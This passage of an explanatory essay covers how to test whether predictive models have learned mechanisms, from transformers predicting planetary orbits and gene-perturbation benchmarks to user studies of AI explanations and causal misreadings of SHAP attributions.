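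When a network that used ordinary numbers predicted many steps ahead, small errors built up until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With the right amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers were more accurate than those that used bins. Without noise, they could be less accurate on large datasets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues found that bins worked better.

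These two changes produced a good predictor, but one that resembled Kepler more than Newton. The third choice was how many past positions the network could see. Newton's laws need only two. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the next position is approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + 0.04 × acceleration

Suppose a planet on a circular orbit is at (1, 0) and was at (0.98, −0.20) one step earlier. Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.02, 0.20). The sun, at (0, 0), pulls with a strength of 1 at this distance. This pull moves the planet 0.04 to the left, to (0.98, 0.20), which is on the circle.

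Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for two kinds of quantity in the networks' activations. The table gives R², which is 1 if a probe recovers the quantity exactly.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network given 100 past positions apparently fitted an ellipse and continued it. The network given two could not fit an ellipse so easily and represented the force instead. The first network also predicted orbits more accurately, so a researcher choosing between them by accuracy would have picked the one that fitted curves.

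The earlier failure therefore does not mean that transformers cannot represent forces. The bins made forces hard to calculate, and the long history made them unnecessary for predicting orbits.

However, the evidence that the two-position network is Newtonian is fairly narrow. The equation above implies that the acceleration is proportional to the difference between the predicted position and the straight-line guess. A probe could therefore find the horizontal and vertical components of the force in any accurate two-position network whose activations represent its inputs and output.

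Every orbit also had the same sun. Two positions are enough to calculate a planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so the network cannot detect a heavier sun. If the sun's pull doubled, the correction in the example should grow from 0.04 to 0.08, but the network would make the same prediction from the same two positions. The suns in Vafa and colleagues' simulations ranged from half to five times the mass of ours, so restricting their network to two positions would not have been enough. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would generalize better to unfamiliar situations.

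### Adding up the effects of two genes

Biologists can run a similar test on cells by raising or suppressing the activity of a chosen gene and measuring how thousands of others respond. The links that researchers have traced inside single-cell foundation models predict these responses poorly. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, the links predicted the direction of a response correctly 56.4 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent, and barely predicted its size.

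Networks might still predict responses well if researchers train them to do so. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models, five of them foundation models, with deliberately simple methods. They used data from an experiment on leukaemia cells in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. They trained the models on all the single-gene changes and half of the pairs, then had them predict the effects of changing the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits.

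Their additive baseline predicts the effect of a pair from the two single changes:

predicted(A and B) = measured(A) + measured(B) − measured(untreated)

Suppose a third gene has an activity of 2.0 in untreated cells, 2.5 when A is raised and 1.8 when B is raised. The baseline predicts 2.5 + 1.8 − 2.0 = 2.3 when both are raised. If the measured value is 2.1, the error for that gene is 0.2. To get the total error for a pair, the researchers squared the errors for the 1,000 most active genes, added them up and took the square root. An error of 0.2 on every gene would give a total of about 6.3.

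All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline, which uses no data on pairs. The result was the same with other sets of genes or with a score that compares only the pattern of changes.

The additive baseline is hard to beat because genes rarely interact in a measurable way. Of the 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a responding gene, only 5,035 (4 per cent) differed detectably from the sum of the single-gene effects. A model that had learned how genes work together should predict these exceptions better than addition does. But none of the seven models identified them better than a second baseline, which assumes that raising the activity of two genes changes nothing. That baseline identifies some exceptions by accident, because it differs most from the additive prediction where the single-gene effects are large.

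Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested predictions of the effects of altering single genes that had not been altered in the training data. No deep-learning model consistently beat either a simple linear model or the average response across all the training interventions. For most responding genes, three of the foundation models predicted the same activity whichever gene was altered.

The best method was a linear model that used the results of interventions on a different cell line. Training on large collections of undisturbed cells was only slightly better than using random numbers. This fits Kendiukhov's evidence that Geneformer had learned little about which genes control which.

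Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, also found that a simple method outperformed the best deep-learning models. *Systema* reports that predicting average responses worked about as well as established methods in tests on ten datasets.

### Scores that reward exaggeration

The Virtual Cell Challenge is a public competition to predict such experiments. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, more than 1,200 teams submitted results to the first round. The organisers had suppressed 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells. Teams could train on some of the results and had to predict others. Three scores determined the ranking:

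- The discrimination score measured whether the predicted response to suppressing a gene was closer to the measured response for that gene than to the responses for other genes.
- The differential expression score measured whether a model identified the genes whose activity rose or fell.
- The mean absolute error measured how far predictions were from the measurements across all genes.

Almost every model had a larger mean absolute error than a baseline that predicted the average. The rules did not penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two scores.

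That meant a team could improve its discrimination score by exaggerating its predictions. Suppose suppressing gene A raises the activity of two other genes by 3 each, while suppressing gene B raises the first by 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged. A model predicts that suppressing A will raise both by 0.5. Adding up the differences for the two genes, this prediction is 5 away from the true response to A and only 0.5 away from the response to B, so the model fails. If the team multiplies the predictions by 100, both become 50, and the distances become 94 and 99.5. The model now passes, even though its average error per gene has risen from 2.5 to 47.

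One participating team published an analysis of this behaviour. The third-placed team scaled its predictions to raise its discrimination score, which the rules allowed. The second-placed team noticed that discrimination counted for about twice as much as differential expression, and designed its model around the scoring. Arc Institute replies that exaggeration was not enough to win, because teams still had to identify the affected genes. It also added a prize for the best average rank across seven measures, which Altos Labs won.

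The overall winner, BioMap Research, combined a neural network with simple statistics, including how often each gene had responded in the training data. The team reported that neural networks alone did not consistently beat statistical baselines on two of the three scores.

The second round was harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), teams received no training set and had to predict responses in six cell lines without having trained their models on altered cells from those lines. The organizers gave them only measurements of the undisturbed cells and a list of genes to suppress. Illumina (2026), the sequencing company that won in November, attributes its success to its Billion Cell Atlas. The winning score was 0.4399, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), whose headline says that the top seven teams all used real experiments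 to find their answers.

The meaning of that result depends on which cells the teams altered. If they suppressed the listed genes in the test cells, the ranking measures laboratory work more than prediction. If they altered other cells and generalised from them, the ranking supports Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' finding that data from interventions are the most useful kind.

### A better result on larger datasets

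Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*. They work for GenBio AI, a company that builds foundation models for biology. They tested more than 600 models, most of which use a simple method. Each gene has an embedding, a list of numbers that describes it. To predict the response to suppressing a new gene, the method averages the responses to suppressing the genes with the most similar embeddings, among those that biologists have already suppressed.

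Cole and colleagues also found little benefit from foundation models on the single-gene data from the leukaemia experiment. On a larger dataset, in which about 2,000 genes were suppressed in each of four cell lines, some embeddings did much better than others. The ten best all drew on existing biological knowledge, such as networks of proteins known to interact, or written descriptions of genes. In leukaemia cells, the best embedding closed 77 per cent of the gap between predicting the average response and the estimated limit set by experimental noise. A network that combined many embeddings reached that limit in two of the four cell lines.

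The disagreement is partly about what counts as a foundation model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested models trained mainly on gene activity in single cells. In Cole and colleagues' ranking, embeddings from one of these models, Geneformer, did worse than predicting the average response. The largest gains came from embeddings built from decades of findings, many of them experimental, about which proteins work together.

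Studies disagree about scGPT, another model trained on gene activity. Cole and colleagues found that it clearly beat a simple statistical summary of the cells, while Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that it did not consistently beat one. Dataset size and the choice of baseline may both matter. Cole and colleagues calculated their summary from undisturbed cells, whereas Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used cells in which biologists had altered genes, which makes their summary harder to beat.

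The results for drugs were weaker. No embedding convincingly beat the simplest baselines at predicting how much each gene's activity would change. Some did better at the easier task of predicting which genes would respond.

Even a model with good results may not have learned a mechanism. When two proteins work together, losing either one often has similar effects, so a model can predict the effect of suppressing a gene by copying the effects of suppressing similar genes. This could save a biologist many experiments, but it would be less useful for a gene unlike any already tested, or for a pair of genes whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

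The evidence also depends on the measure used to score predictions. *VCBench* (2026) reports that a model can make better predictions overall while missing many of the affected genes. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that foundation models have done better on recent benchmarks that use different measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out".

### From predicted responses to causal graphs

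One way to judge predicted responses is to test whether causal relationships can be inferred from them. In *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, Alwani and Wang present PerturbCausal, a benchmark that feeds models' predictions into four causal discovery algorithms, including PC and NOTEARS. If the predictions could replace laboratory experiments, the algorithms should recover the causal links between genes that real interventions support.

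Three of the four models tested did not find causes significantly better than a linear regression trained only on undisturbed cells, even though the models were meant to predict the effects of interventions. The fourth, Arc Institute's STATE, did better, with an F1 score of 0.462, but Alwani and Wang say it still missed more than half of the real causal arrows.

They trace the failures to predictions that are too similar. The models predict that suppressing almost any gene will affect many others in much the same way. This helps explain both why Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that predictions varied too little between interventions and why other researchers found that predicted effects were too large.

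Correcting the sizes of the predicted changes is not enough, because the largest change may still be assigned to the wrong gene. Suppose suppressing gene A changes gene B by 1 and leaves C and D alone, but a model predicts changes of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. A discovery algorithm might draw arrows from A to all three. Alwani and Wang's correction, quantile matching, replaces the largest predicted change with the largest real one, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. The predictions become 0, 1 and 0, which are realistic sizes, but the only arrow now points to C instead of B. In the benchmark, the correction fixed the sizes exactly but closed only about 40 per cent of the gap in recovering the graphs.

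The results from STATE and from Cole and colleagues suggest that newer models, or models with better information about genes, can beat simple baselines. PerturbCausal adds that predictions that beat a baseline may still be too poor to replace an experiment for finding causes.

### Designing a fair test

The experiments on orbits and cells suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to know whether a predictor has learned a mechanism.

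1. Hold out whole interventions. If some cells with a suppressed gene are in the training data and others are in the test, the model needs only to remember the response. A new pair of familiar genes is a fairly easy test, a new gene is harder, and a new type of cell may be harder still. For the glucose predictor, the clinic could keep all infused patients out of the training data and test on them. For an orbit network, researchers could change the mass of the sun.

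2. Include a trivial baseline, and give it the same data as the model. Good candidates are no change, the average response, and the sum of single effects. Sun, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, show how much this matters. On curated datasets, they predicted each gene's response by taking its most common response in the training data, whichever gene was suppressed. This was right 62 to 80 per cent of the time. On the full, unfiltered data, the same method collapsed, so part of the apparent success came from how people had selected the data.

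3. Try to cheat before anyone else does. Multiply the predictions by 100, shuffle them between interventions, or submit the same average response for all of them. If the score goes up or stays high, it does not measure what it should. Several scores are harder to cheat than one, but only if a bad result on any of them counts against the model.

4. Compare the sizes of effects as well as their order. Breakfasts of 20, 60 and 100 grams raise the glucose reading by 8, 24 and 40. A model that predicts 4, 12 and 20 ranks them correctly, and its predictions correlate perfectly with the measurements, but every effect is half the size it should be. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues point out that a common correlation score for gene predictions ignores errors of this kind. Plotting measured effects against predicted ones would reveal the problem, because the points would lie on a line with a slope of 2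 instead of 1.

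## Checking what people conclude from an explanation

Researchers can test an explanation much as they test a predictor, by giving it to people and checking what they then get right. This test is separate from checking whether the explanation is faithful. Bjøru and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation still misleads someone who misreads it, and that people may find an explanation easier to understand when it confirms what they already believe.

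Whether an explanation is understandable therefore depends on what a particular person can do with it. The formula 0.4·G − 0.16·C − 43.7 fully and faithfully describes how the glucose predictor computes its log odds. An engineer can use it to work out any prediction, but a patient might notice only the minus sign in front of the breakfast term, C, and decide to eat more.

### Three tests for a reader

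Suppose the clinic flags anyone whose predicted probability of diabetes is at least 50 per cent, and a doctor has just read an explanation of the predictor. Researchers could ask her to do three things.

1. Predict the output for a new patient. The predictor flags a reading of 130 after 20 grams of carbohydrate but not after 80 grams. It flags only about 15 per cent of all patients, so someone who always answered "not flagged" would be right 85 per cent of the time. The test should include equal numbers of both.
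2. Predict the result of an intervention. For the fasting patient with a reading of 125, correcting the breakfast entry to 60 grams removes the flag, whereas actually eating 60 grams before the test would not. A doctor who gives the same answer to both questions has confused the record with the patient.
3. Decline a conclusion that the explanation does not support, such as that a bigger breakfast would lower the patient's risk of diabetes. The test also needs conclusions that the explanation does support, or a doctor who declined everything would get full marks.

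A control group should answer the same questions without seeing the explanation, because people may already know some of the answers.

### Satisfaction without much more accuracy

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested 127 people on a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants predicted the app's decisions for 40 people and saw the correct answer each time. One group also saw counterfactual explanations, such as that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group saw causal explanations, such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units". The control group saw only the decision. Everyone then predicted 40 more decisions without help.

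| Explanation | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| None | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactual explanations improved accuracy by 4.6 percentage points over no explanation. The paper reports an effect size of 0.22 for this difference, but its means and standard deviations give about 0.6. The causal group's accuracy did not differ significantly from either other group's. The differences in attitude were larger. Satisfaction was 0.76 standard deviations higher with counterfactual explanations than with causal ones, and trust was 0.88 higher.

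Both kinds of explanation named the same feature, and "causal" meant only that the sentence contained "because". The experiment therefore compares two wordings of an explanation. It does not test whether people benefit from seeing a causal graph.

Four later experiments used the same app and a fictional one about chemical safety. In one, 177 people rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones but predicted the apps' decisions equally well with either. They predicted 66 per cent of the driving app's decisions correctly and 56 per cent of the chemical app's, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

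In another study, 173 people decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Their decisions matched the app's more often after counterfactual explanations, but the effect was small and depended on the app's answer. Causal explanations worked better when the answer was "over the limit" or "unsafe".

The most revealing experiment reversed all of the app's decisions and explanations. After 16 examples, people correctly predicted the faulty driving app's decisions only 42 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. They seem to have predicted what a working app would decide. So some of people's success at predicting a working app probably comes from knowing about alcohol rather than from understanding the app. The same could happen when doctors test an explanation of the glucose predictor, because they already know a great deal about glucose.

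Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, included attribution scores in the comparison. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of an AI model. Each participant saw no explanation, attribution scores showing the importance of each feature, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual that gave a range of values. For the fasting patient, a single counterfactual might be that the predictor would not flag her if she had eaten a breakfast of 40 grams, and a range might be that it would not flag her at 40 grams or more.

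When people could see the AI's price and the explanation, only those given ranges estimated the true prices significantly better than the control group. In the researchers' statistical model, ranges reduced error by 0.164, single counterfactuals by 0.123 and importance scores by 0.097. The differences between the three were not statistically significant, although the abstract describes ranges as clearly superior to the other explanations.

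None of the explanations helped people predict the AI's estimates for new houses. People may therefore have estimated prices better because they followed the AI more closely, since they usually made larger errors on their own. When people could choose between the AI's estimate and their own, those given ranges chose the AI's more often than the control group did. This difference disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten facts about each house.

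Relying more on an AI is an improvement only if people can tell when it is wrong. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. People who saw the app's rules felt they understood it better than the control group did, but they were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow that advice even when it was incorrect.

People's ratings of an explanation cannot reveal this problem. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that satisfaction among about 200 participants depended mainly on whether they trusted an explanation and thought its suggestion feasible. The fasting patient might trust the suggestion to eat 40 grams of carbohydrate and find it feasible, even though following it would not remove the flag.

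Medical AI research often omits explanations. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies of AI for kidney disease and found that only 16 reported a method for explaining the model. Most of that work was technical and had no clinical validation.

### Attribution scores reported as causes

Researchers who publish attribution scores misread them too. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list three kinds of claim that have appeared in applied papers. In terms of the glucose example, they are:

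- Breakfast caused the prediction.
- One more gram of carbohydrate would change the prediction by breakfast's share.
- Breakfast matters more than some other input for diabetes itself.

No standard attribution method supports these claims without strong further assumptions. An analyst could check the claim about what caused the prediction by editing the breakfast entry and running the model again. The claim about one more gram treats breakfast's share as the change in the prediction per added gram. That share was −30 percentage points for the patient who ate the pancakes, but adding a gram to her record would lower her prediction by only about a third of a percentage point. The score describes a model, so it does not directly support the claim about diabetes itself.

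A survey of business research gives an idea of how common such mistakes are. It found 150 papers, 109 of them in leading journals, that used SHAP or a similar method, LIME, to explain a model. Of these, 42 per cent used the results to draw conclusions about the data instead of the model. The most common conclusion was that an input had a positive or negative relationship with the outcome, expressed in phrases such as "has a positive impact on". Some of these claims may have been only about association, so the share of papers that made causal claims could be lower.

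In medicine, *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* found that 63 of 76 publications used SHAP, which leaves many opportunities for the same mistake. A caution in the text may not prevent it. *Unraveling the Impact of Serum Zinc Levels on Chronic Kidney Disease* states in its methods section that its SHAP results are not "evidence of causal importance", but its title uses the word "impact", and someone who reads only the title won't see the caution.

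SHAP's own documentation also advises caution. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, a chart for a customer retention model ranks the number of bugs a customer has reported among the three most important inputs. Heavy users might both report more bugs and stay longer, in which case adding bugs would not improve retention.

Causal wording is common in the social sciences even without AI. University of Pennsylvania researchers used language models to classify 194,631 articles based on cross-sectional data, which generally cannot support causal claims. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), 46 per cent used causal language in their titles or abstracts, and the annual rate rose from 20 per cent in 2000 to 60 per cent in 2024. In an experiment with 1,105 people, readers often took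 such abstracts as causal evidence. On their University of Pennsylvania page, *Narrative License*, the researchers write that few authors intend to deceive. They think the wording comes more often from wanting to tell a clear story and from academic rewards for novelty and confidence.

### Páez's case for understanding instead of explanation

If people can misread a faithful explanation, perhaps researchers should aim directly at understanding. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues that they should and suggests replacing "explainable AI" with "understandable AI". He is replying to the philosophers Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher, who hold that traditional accounts of scientific explanation apply to neural networks however complex the networks are.

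Páez assumes that a scientific explanation must be a true description of what produced the outcome. Carl Hempel's account also requires the explanation to derive the outcome from general laws. Erasmus and his co-authors treat a network's weights as the laws, but Páez objects that the weights are facts about one network and that nobody can relate them to inputs such as age or income. Other accounts require physical causes. Páez regards a network's calculations as mathematics, so he considers any talk of causes inside it only an analogy. The computer's circuits are physical, but describing them would not show how the network reaches its decisions.

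Páez also argues that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many sets of weights fit the data equally well. This is his weakest point, since an engineer with access to the network can read its weights. His objection about physical causes also doesn't affect Woodward's account, which requires only that changing one thing would change another. He accepts that Woodward's account would suit AI better. But he complains that existing counterfactual methods usually treat inputs as unconnected, so they show how to change an output without showing why it changes.

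Páez proposes to judge understanding by what people can do with a system, such as predict how it would respond to a change, repair it, or game it. A short decision tree that imitates a network can provide this understanding if it is "true enough" for the user's purpose. Understanding can then be measured, and Páez criticises researchers for rarely measuring it. He reports that only 36 of 117 papers (31 per cent) on counterfactual explanations included user studies. Warren and colleagues put the figure from the same survey at 21 per cent.

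One objection is that an unfaithful explanation can produce only a feeling of understanding. People generally overestimate how well they understand causal mechanisms, and a simple explanation of a network may make them more confident without making them right. Páez builds on Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski's account of understanding, but they disagree with him here. They hold that understanding a system requires being able to draw correct conclusions about what would happen if things were different.

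Suppose a nurse is told that the predictor flags patients with readings of 138 or more. This rule leaves out breakfast but matches the predictor's decision for about 95 per cent of patients, so she would usually predict the decision correctly in ordinary new cases. But she would expect no change if someone corrected the breakfast entry of the patient with a reading of 125, and that correction actually removes the flag.

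Páez could answer that the nurse has failed a test of use, so she does not understand the predictor on his account either. The two positions are then close, if the tests include interventions. A rule can be true enough for guessing who will be flagged but wrong as a guide to correcting records, so whoever supplies a simplified explanation should specify which changes it holds for.

### What to put in writing

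For the fasting patient, a written explanation should state five things.

1. **The system explained.** It is the predictor, not the patient's body.
2. **The intervention.** Someone changes the breakfast entry from 0 to 60 grams and leaves the reading at 125.
3. **The assumed causal graph.** Breakfast and diabetes both affect the reading, and neither affects the other. The new prediction does not depend on this assumption, but any statement about what eating would do does.
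4. **The uncertainty.** The predictor really does output 99.8 per cent before the change and 3.4 per cent after it, but these may not be the right probabilities. If the noise in readings had a standard deviation of 12 instead of 10, the right figures would be 97.9 and 5.5 per cent.
5. **The conclusions it does not support.** It gives no reason to think that eating breakfast would lower the patient's risk of diabetes.

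A bad summary would be:

> Skipping breakfast raised this patient's risk of diabetes to 99.8 per cent.

A corrected version is:

> Correcting the breakfast entry from 0 to 60 grams while leaving the reading at 125 would lower the model's predicted probability of diabetes from 99.8 to 3.4 per cent. This does not mean that eating breakfast would lower the patient's risk.

The assumed graph and the uncertainty can go in a note beneath the sentence. Specialists need more detail if the explanation uses attribution scores. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist includes what the scores compare the patient with, how the method fills in missing inputs, and how much the results vary between runs. Causal misreading comes under the last item, known failure modes, so a doctor who reads only the first line on a screen would miss it.

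The clinic can also test the wording before using it. It could show each version to a different group of doctors and ask both groups whether the patient should eat more breakfast. If doctors who read the corrected sentence still answer yes, that sentence needs rewriting.
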